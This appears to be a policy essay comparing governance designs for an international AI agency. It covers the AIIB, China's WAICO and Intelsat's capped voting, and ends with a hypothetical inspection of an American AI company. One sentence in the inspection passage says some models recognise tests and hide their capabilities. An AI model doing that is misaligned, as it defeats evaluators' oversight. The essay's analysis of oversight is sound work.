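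Nigeria's position sounded closer to Washington's. Its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, accepted that AI could help to wage war but stressed its uses in health, farming and education. He said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." A government with this view might resist an agency that focused on catastrophic risk, whoever led it, and might be more interested in one that offered access and training.

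India defended each country's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. India is large enough to hope for its own AI companies, so it has less reason than Barbados to accept common rules in exchange for a vote on them. It took part in the G7 talks in June but was not among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier AI.

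Kenya and South Africa did sign that appeal, which asks UN members to explore an international institution. Their signatures are evidence that developing countries don't oppose such a body in principle, though agreeing to explore one commits them to very little. Kenya also attended the G7 talks, and may be keeping both options open until it knows what each would offer.

These governments share some of China's complaints but not its whole position. Many of them want cheaper access to AI and will probably take it from whichever power offers it. Many also share the G77's old grievances about the IAEA. But Nigeria dislikes alarm about AI, while Pakistan is interested in slowing it down, so they would vote differently on an inspection, and neither Washington nor Beijing could count on a bloc.

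A UN body would not automatically free countries from dependence on American companies. The UN's scientific panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services can have access to AI but lose "practical control" over how it works and how well it suits them. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) points out that the panel's remedy, a global AI fund, might itself depend on computing power and expertise donated by those companies.

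Developing countries' demand for sovereignty could also make capture easier. CSIS reports that many of them stressed governments' right to shape the scientific panel, while Western states generally preferred to choose experts on merit. If governments choose the experts, poorer countries can make sure they are represented, but the United States and China can also choose theirs, and they have the most to gain from friendly scientists. A compromise would be to reserve places for each region and let an independent committee choose among the candidates.

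A US-led forum could meet Pakistan's objection by letting members from several regions decide who loses access. It could meet Barbados's objection by opening the drafting to everyone who wants to join. Both changes would make the forum more attractive to the countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. They would also leave the United States with less control over access than it exercised alone in June.

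## Institutions founded and hosted by China: the AIIB and WAICO

China objects to the American veto at the IMF and to groups open only to countries friendly with the United States. It has also founded and hosts international organisations of its own, where it had the chance to avoid both practices. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in Beijing has a ten-year record. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai has members and a founding agreement but has not yet begun operating.

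### China's veto at the AIIB

The AIIB lends for roads, power lines, ports and other infrastructure, mostly in Asia. It opened on 16 January 2016 and has about 110 members, including Britain, Germany, France and India. The United States and Japan never joined, and the Obama administration tried to talk its allies out of joining.

Votes at the AIIB depend mainly on how much capital a member subscribes. China subscribed $29.8 billion of a planned $100 billion and has between 26% and 27% of the votes. India comes second with less than 8%. The charter requires three-quarters of the votes, and the agreement of two-thirds of the member countries, to elect or dismiss the president, raise the bank's capital or amend the charter. The other members together hold just under 75% of the votes, so China has a blocking share, as the United States does at the IMF. Each country has roughly one and a half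 percentage points more than it needs to block a decision.

Chinese officials said in 2015 that China was not seeking a veto and that its share might shrink as more countries joined. Membership has since almost doubled, but China still has more than a quarter of the votes. The founders had divided almost all the capital among themselves, so latecomers could take only small stakes. Creating a lot of new capital for them would take a 75% vote, which China could block.

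China can defend its votes at the AIIB as the United States defends its own at the IMF. It put in the most money, and its share of the votes is smaller than its roughly 30% share of the capital. But it can also veto any change to the shares, as the United States can at the IMF. Beijing can't easily call the American veto "institutional hegemony" while treating its own as natural.

As at the IMF, the veto doesn't apply to loans. The bank's 12 directors approve them by a simple majority of the votes cast, so China needs the support of directors with nearly another quarter of the votes to win. The directors live outside Beijing, where the bank is based, whereas IMF directors work at the IMF's headquarters. Since 2019 the president has been able to approve some loans alone unless a director asks for a Board decision. This saves time and money but makes the choice of president more important.

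### The president, the seat and Taiwan

The AIIB has had two presidents, Jin Liqun until January 2026 and Zou Jiayi since then. Both are Chinese former vice-ministers of finance. The charter requires only that the president come from the bank's home region, which covers Asia and Oceania, so an Indian or an Australian could hold the job, but no candidate can win without China's votes.

The top jobs at other international lenders have been no more open to other nationalities. Every president of the World Bank has been American, every head of the IMF European, and every president of the Asian Development Bank Japanese. The AIIB has appointed vice-presidents from a fairly wide range of countries, including Britain, Germany and India. China has therefore handled leadership much as the United States, Europe and Japan have. That is a reason not to single China out, but it also gives other countries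 little reason to expect better from a Chinese-led AI body.

The charter also puts the headquarters in Beijing. Moving it would take an amendment, which China could block.

Taiwan's failed bid to join is a clearer example of a rule that served China. Taiwan applied in 2015 to be a founding member, and China turned it down. Under the charter, an applicant that isn't sovereign can join only if the member responsible for its foreign relations applies on its behalf or consents. Jin said China's finance ministry would have to apply for Taiwan. Taiwan's government refused and gave up the bid in 2016. Taiwan has belonged to the Asian Development Bank since the 1960s, so its exclusion wasn't inevitable for a bank in the region.

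Stone's search for exceptions would miss this case, because China had helped to write the rule that kept Taiwan out.

### Loans to India and a freeze on Russia

It is harder to say whether China influences the bank's lending. India has been the largest borrower, although it has a border dispute with China and has stayed out of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. On 15 June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Himalayas and 20 Indians died. Two days later the AIIB approved a $750 million loan for India's response to COVID-19.

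That counts against the idea that China uses the bank to punish its opponents. China might still have used its influence to win over a rival, as Thacker thinks the United States did through IMF loans in the Cold War. But a loan two days after a deadly battle looks more like the bank's normal procedure.

The AIIB also acted against a country friendly to China. In March 2022, about a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its business in Russia and Belarus. Russia was its third-largest shareholder, and China had refused to condemn the invasion. The AIIB raises money by selling bonds to international investors, and lending to a country under heavy sanctions could have damaged the bank's credit rating. China may have agreed that the suspension was prudent, so this is only moderate evidence that the bank is independent. It is better evidence that an organisation can't simply serve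 its largest member when it needs outsiders' trust.

Researchers have much less evidence on the AIIB than on the IMF. The AIIB has made a few hundred loans in ten years. It made many of the early ones jointly with the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, whose staff had often prepared the project, so a pattern in those loans might have nothing to do with China.

In a 2023 article, Jing Qian, James Vreeland and Jianzhi Zhao found that developing countries that had helped to found the AIIB went on to take fewer infrastructure projects from the American-led World Bank. This suggests that borrowers treat the AIIB as an alternative, which would weaken American leverage over them even if China never influenced a loan. The result does not show whether AIIB loans follow Chinese interests.

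### Bob Pickard's allegations

The most serious accusation against the AIIB came from Bob Pickard, a Canadian who had been its head of communications for 15 months. He resigned in June 2023 and left China. He wrote on Twitter that the bank was "dominated by Communist Party members" and had a toxic culture. He later likened the party members there to a secret police. He also said membership did not serve Canada's interests.

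The bank called his comments "baseless and disappointing" and reported in July that its own review had found no evidence for them. Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, had suspended all Canadian government activity at the bank within hours of the resignation. In December 2023 she kept the suspension in place and said that Canada would consult other members. No other member suspended its activity.

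Neither side's account is easy to check. Pickard was one employee on bad terms with his employer, and the bank was investigating itself. The presence of party members proves little, because the Communist Party has about 100 million members, including many senior Chinese officials and bankers. But Pickard also alleged that the members at the bank formed a separate chain of command. Under the bank's charter, staff owe their duty "entirely to the Bank and to no other authority", and a party that expects discipline from its members could bring them into conflict with that duty. Pickard's account was mostly about who had power in the office, and it leaves open whether the party changed any loan.

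The United States once put similar pressure on its own citizens. From 1953 it investigated the loyalty of Americans working for the UN, and several lost their jobs in the anti-communist campaigns. In both cases, a government could pressure staff of its own nationality through their careers and families at home, whatever their contracts said. A host government can pressure many more people this way, since organisations usually hire much of their staff locally.

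An AI agency could ask an outside investigator to examine a complaint like Pickard's, so that members would not have to choose between a former employee's word and the management's. It could also limit how many senior staff come from any one country, including the host.

### What is known about WAICO's rules

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an AI organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the organisation, called WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its seat in Shanghai. WAICO is not part of the UN, although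 Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

Chinese announcements list the subjects of the agreement but not its rules. Xinhua reported in July that the text covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership, among other things. It did not report how many votes China has, who chooses the head, who pays or how many countries must ratify before the agreement takes effect. The Chinese legislature's 6 November decision to ratify the agreement is one sentence long and does not include the text.

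To tell whether China controls WAICO, one would need to know how its members vote, how its head is chosen and who funds it. Xinhua mentions "sovereign equality" and consultation among the members, which might mean one vote each or decisions by consensus. Under consensus, China would have a veto, but so would every other member, including Laos. Neither phrase rules out a permanent Chinese head or a budget that comes mostly from China.

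China also founded the International Organization for Mediation, which helps to settle disputes between states and opened in Hong Kong in October 2025. Its first secretary-general is Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong. Both presidents of the AIIB have also been Chinese, so WAICO is likely to have a Chinese head too, though three appointments are a small sample.

### Who joined

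The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia were among them. None of the signatories that China has named belongs to the European Union or the G7.

Many governments came to Shanghai that week without signing. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the next day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some may have needed more time, as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a meeting at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign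 Representatives* (2026). Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed in the same two days, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, equal to about a fifth of the UN's membership. China was the first to ratify, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the country would help get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government, so China seems to keep the official record of who has joined.

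Governments can join WAICO and still work with countries other than China. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in setting up the organisation, and Caixin Global reports that he offered to host its Central Asian office. Two months later he was among the first leaders to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. Such governments have given up little by joining so far, and according to Xinhua, membership doesn't affect their cooperation with others.

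### A body without inspectors

Xinhua describes three kinds of work for WAICO. It would help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It would match countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and encourage open-source development. It would also support the UN's goals and its role in governing AI.

The list does not include inspection or binding rules. Xinhua calls WAICO a platform for cooperation that will not place "unnecessary" limits on any country's AI development. WAICO is therefore a poor substitute for the agency proposed in the Finnish and Norwegian call, and it gives a dominant state fewer decisions worth controlling.

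But matching buyers with suppliers could still be valuable to China. Suppose Tanzania asks WAICO for a system that helps doctors read X-rays. If the staff compare products from several countries and recommend a Chinese one because it is cheap and works well, that is ordinary influence. If they recommend Chinese products regardless of the alternatives, China has captured that part of WAICO without keeping out an inspector or manipulating a vote. The other members might not notice, since few have the expertise to compare the products themselves.

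Chinese money could have a similar effect. Caixin Global reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. He made these promises on China's behalf at the launch of WAICO, which is meant to do the same work. If China pays for the courses directly, it can choose the students and the syllabus without asking the other members. Earmarked contributions cause the same problem at the WHO, but WAICO's largest donor would also be its host.

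### An answer to exclusion, or a Chinese channel?

China presents WAICO as a response to poorer countries' complaints. Xi called it a major step to "answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The state-run Economic Daily, in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argued that developing countries were badly under-represented and that the rules for AI remained fragmented. Guterres, who has no obvious reason to favour a rival to the UN, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

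The Chinese case has considerable merit. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, and in June it showed that it could cut off foreign users of American models without notice. OpenAI's proposed forum would probably admit democracies first. A country such as Laos or Togo that wants training and cheap AI has few other organizations to turn to, and WAICO is open to any state. The AIIB's history also supports the Chinese case to some extent, because China built the bank while Congress was delaying the voting power that the IMF had promised to emerging economies.

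American critics expect Chinese-led governance to spread Chinese politics along with Chinese products. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), written two months before the signing, describes how this could happen, though it does not mention WAICO. China's rules require developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% are "illegal and negative". In practice this removes much that the Communist Party dislikes. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the bias remains when users run the models on their own computers and remove the basic filters.

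Wong and Fedasiuk think such rules spread most effectively together with equipment. By their figures, Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that already has Chinese servers and Chinese advisers may copy Chinese regulations for convenience. American companies would then have to build censored versions of their models, give up the market, or accept damage to their reputation at home.

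The argument is plausible for products but weaker for organisations, because China sold most of that equipment before WAICO existed and could go on selling it without WAICO. Wong and Fedasiuk, who both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also concede that China's diplomacy may so far have been more show than substance. They advocate American competitiveness, so they count a rule that helps Chinese exporters as harmful even if the importing country is content with it. They recommend that the United States take part in international bodies rather than boycott them.

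The two readings are compatible. Poorer countries can have real grievances, and China can found an organisation that addresses them while also giving China the headquarters, and perhaps the leadership and control of the budget. The AIIB suggests what a moderate version would look like. China took a veto, the presidency and the headquarters, and excluded Taiwan, but it let the bank lend to India and freeze its business with Russia. The bank had British, German and Indian shareholders watching it, and investors could refuse to buy its bonds. WAICO has no other member with an AI industry comparable to China's, and as far as is known it needs no money from anyone but China. It may therefore lack the restraints that seem to have worked on the AIIB.

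WAICO also gives China more bargaining power in negotiations over a global agency. If China dislikes the terms, it can work with its partners through WAICO instead, much as the AIIB gave borrowers another source of loans. An early sign of how China means to run WAICO will be whether the promised training places are provided through a budget that all 38 members can vote on or remain with Chinese ministries.

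## Votes tied to capability: Intelsat and a worked example for an AI agency

China has not published WAICO's voting rules, and no AI agency has yet had to decide how many votes its most advanced member should get. Intelsat, an international consortium that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, had to decide this in 1964. The United States, then the only member that could build and launch such satellites, began with a majority of the votes and gave up that majority within a decade.

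### A company with 61% of the votes

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, although the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Each country in Intelsat chose a body to invest and vote on its behalf. Most chose a ministry or a telecommunications authority, and the United States chose Comsat.

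A member's quota set both its share of the costs and its share of the votes. The negotiators based quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls. Including domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam raised the American figure. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61% for Comsat, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia and 2% for Japan. Later members could take no more than 17% between them, so Comsat's share could not fall below 83% of 61%, or 50.6%.

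Comsat could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. But 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, the type of satellite and Comsat's own fee, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. France and West Germany had 12.2 between them, so their support was not enough. For the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 extra votes if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Comsat could then proceed without European support. The United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations to balance the Europeans.

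Comsat also managed the system. It drafted the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose the contractors, although a committee of members had to approve contracts above $500,000. The other members therefore voted mostly on proposals that the largest member had written. American officials also expected a say in how Comsat voted. In a memo from the late 1960s, now in the US National Archives, one official recommended that Comsat "be instructed to vote against" a proposal on regional satellite systems.

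The Europeans limited American control somewhat by negotiating together. Comsat wanted to deal with them one at a time, but they refused, according to the 1964 *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. They considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology, so they settled for the special majorities and a promise to renegotiate within a few years.

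### The agreement of 1971

The new talks opened in Washington in February 1969. American officials wanted to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present", according to a US government paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. Most of the 69 members wanted an international organisation instead. The talks lasted 27 months, and by the end Intelsat had 79 members.

Members began signing the resulting *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) in August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. Votes on Intelsat's Board of Governors were weighted by each member's actual use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. The other governors shared any excess equally.

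The cap alone would not have ended the American veto. Major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, and if Comsat had 40%, the other governors had only 60%. A second rule removed the veto by letting a proposal pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they had. On a Board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule Comsat, which now needed three allies to block a decision.

Comsat's management contract was to end in February 1979, and an international staff led by a director general would then take over. The Board would choose the director general, and an assembly with one vote per country would confirm the choice. The agreement required the director general to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so Comsat could still hope for business.

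The United States also gave way on regional satellites. It had wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted the right to launch their own. Under the compromise, Intelsat would assess whether a separate system would harm it, but its findings were only recommendations. By 1985 the United States was benefiting from this concession, because its regulator had just approved private competitors to Intelsat. Abbott Washburn, who had led the American delegation, pointed out that the country could go ahead even if the other members objected (COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985)).

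### Why Washington accepted less control

The United States had promised to renegotiate, but the 1964 agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so it could have stalled. Washburn, who had helped to make the deal, thought Comsat's managers gave way because they were "forward-looking" and saw that an organisation with so many members had to change. There were also less flattering reasons for giving way.

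By 1971 the United States had most of what it wanted from Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the United States had knowingly traded long-term influence for speed and early control. The most important early choice was the type of satellite. The United States wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries because they work with cheaper ground stations. Intelsat chose them and covered every continent by 1969.

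The United States also wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War, and a system that it clearly ran for its own benefit would have been poor propaganda. The country needed other governments to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, later pointed out that members also shared the financial risk.

The United States kept an important form of control outside the voting system because other countries relied on its rockets. France and West Germany needed one to launch their joint satellite, Symphonie, which went up in 1974. Washington agreed to the launch only if they did not use the satellite commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

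### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They argue that any workable plan has to appeal to the United States. Weighted votes would leave the United States mainly in control, while special majorities would give its allies a real say. Intelsat also formed quickly, in the two years after Congress created Comsat, because few countries took part and left the hardest questions for later.

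MacAskill developed the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, partly so that the leading country can't use the technology to become a dictatorship. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win every simple majority vote, so its partners' influence would depend on which decisions required a larger majority.

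One weakness of the plan is that it relies on renegotiation. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a lead in AI might grow instead, which would give the United States less reason to accept a cap later. Its partners could protect themselves by writing the cap and its starting date into the first agreement.

AI also has more important military uses than communications satellites do, so the United States might refuse to share the technology. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military systems because of American arms export rules. But American AI companies depend on Dutch machinery and Taiwanese factories for their chips, which gives other countries more leverage than Europe had in 1964.

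Some critics would rather leave AGI to companies and encourage investors in many countries to buy shares in them, which they consider more practical if AGI is close. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized countries build advanced AI together without the United States or China. This would give them the outside option that the Europeans lacked. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries. But by its figures, the G7 countries other than the United States have about a fourteenth as much AI computing power as the United States, so the plan depends on heavy investment and finding cheaper methods.

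Intelsat is a worse model for an inspectorate than for a joint project. It sold a service, so it made sense to give the heaviest users the most votes. In an agency that inspected AI companies, votes based on computing power would go mainly to the countries with the most to inspect.

### Who could pass or block a decision

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and all other countries 10%. These figures are based on where the machines are located, so an American company's data centre in Norway counts as Norwegian.

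Suppose all 193 UN members joined an AI agency and voted on every proposal. If each had one vote, a simple majority would be 97. Any 97 countries could pass or block a proposal, even if none of them had an AI supercomputer. The United States and China could not do either with only their two votes.

If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have 75 votes out of 100, China would have 15, and the other 191 countries would share 10. Under a simple majority, the United States could pass any measure alone, and the other countries' combined 25 votes could not pass anything it opposed.

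If decisions required an 85% majority, the United States could still block any decision, but it would need ten more votes to pass one. China could supply them, and the two countries would together have 90 votes, enough to overrule the other 191.

Whether China would have a veto depends on how its share is rounded. A proposal needs 85 of the 100 votes, so China could block one alone only if it had more than 15. Abecassis and colleagues put American computing power at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia model, and China's at 231,000. If the American figure is 75% of the total, the total is about 1,439,000 and China's share is 16.1%, enough for a veto.

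In practice the rounding would matter less than this suggests. Even with exactly 15 votes, China could block a proposal with the help of any country that had some of the remaining ten. The effect would be large only if the other 191 countries always voted together. On the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member's votes are decisive, the United States would then have 60% of the power, China 20%, and the other countries together 20%. If China had 16 votes and the others nine, the United States and China would have 50% each and the others nothing.

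An 85% rule would also fail to protect the smaller members if China stayed out. The United States would then have 75 of the remaining 85 votes, or 88%, and could pass everything alone.

A cap of 40 votes, as at Intelsat, would leave the agency with 35 American votes to reassign, and the method matters as much as the cap:

- If the agency cancelled them, only 65 votes would remain. The United States would have 40 of these, or 62%, and could still pass anything alone under a simple majority.
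- If it divided them in proportion to computing power, the other members' 25 votes would grow to 60. China would have 36 and the other 191 countries 24.
- If it divided them equally, as Intelsat did, each of the other 192 members would gain 0.18 votes. China would have 15.2 and the other 191 countries 44.8.

With the equal division and a simple majority, neither leading power could pass or block anything alone. The United States would need just over ten more votes, which 55 countries without any supercomputers could provide. China could also provide them, giving the two countries 55.2 votes together. Under an 85% majority, the United States would regain its veto. China would have one by only 0.2 votes, so that result also depends on rounding.

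A double majority would require more than half of the votes by computing power and the support of at least 97 countries. The United States could block any proposal with its 75 votes, and so could any 97 countries together. If the agency also capped American votes at 40 and divided the excess equally among the other countries, the United States would lose its veto. The United States and China could still block a proposal together, because the other countries would have only 44.8 votes, but the two would need the support of 95 more countries to pass one.

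| Rule | US can pass alone | US can block alone | China can block alone | US and China can pass together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | No | No | No | No |
| Compute, simple majority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compute, 85% majority | No | Yes | Depends on rounding | Yes |
| Capped compute, simple majority | No | No | No | Yes |
| Double majority, no cap | No | Yes | No | No |
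| Double majority with cap | No | No | No | No |

The capped results assume an equal division of the excess. One state, one vote would protect members from both leading powers, but it would give those powers little reason to join. The capped double majority would also protect members and would at least give the United States and China a joint veto. The United States might still refuse to join without a veto of its own.

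Any formula that based votes on computing power would also reward countries for building more of what the agency was meant to control. But it would give them a reason to declare their data centres, since hidden ones would earn no votes.

### A hypothetical inspection

Even if neither power controlled the vote, the agency might still be unable to inspect an American company properly. Suppose the agency uses a capped double majority, and some members suspect that an American company has used a data centre in Ohio to secretly train a model above the agency's danger threshold.

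The suspicion has to be based on some evidence. Commercial satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment but can't show what the computers are doing. The US government probably knows more, but it says nothing. China passes on a tip, which Washington dismisses as a rival's fabrication.

China and 150 other countries vote to inspect. China has 15.2 votes. The others have 27.3 from the equal division and eight of the ten that come from other countries' computing power. The total is 50.5, so the proposal narrowly passes and the United States loses. A small revision to the compute estimates could have reversed the result.

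The inspectors now need access to the model. Under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, the company needs a licence before it can let foreign inspectors use the model. The Commerce Department takes three months to decide, and meanwhile the company offers its own test results. The Panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share.

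The inspectors would rather test a copy of the model on the agency's computers. They would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough advanced chips to run it. The company refuses to hand over the weights. The agency has few chips, and the best chips are an American design that the US government can stop it from buying. So the inspectors agree to work on the company's machines.

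They also need people who can design difficult tests. The Panel found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand the technology's rapid changes, so the agency borrows specialists from the US government's testing centre, much as the IAEA uses cost-free experts. Some models can recognise a test and hide what they can do. Looking inside the model for signs of this requires deeper access, which the company refuses, citing trade secrecy.

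Five months after the vote, the director reports that the inspectors found no violation in the material they saw. The United States cast no veto and may not have broken any rule. One such case would not prove capture, because the company might be innocent, but a pattern of such cases would, even if the United States lost every vote.

The agency's founders could prepare for some of this. The charter could require members to license inspectors in advance and let the agency report an unreasonable delay as a violation in itself. The agency could buy its own chips before a dispute arose. It could also seek sales records from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips, to estimate how many had gone to Ohio. Taiwan is not a UN member and would have no vote, but it could provide evidence that did not come from Washington or Beijing.

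An inspection of a Chinese company would run into different obstacles. The United States would gladly supply tips and experts, but it would want a guilty verdict. China would control the inspectors' visas and their access to the data centre. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which inspectors could download and test without permission, but they would still need access to the company to test a model before its release.
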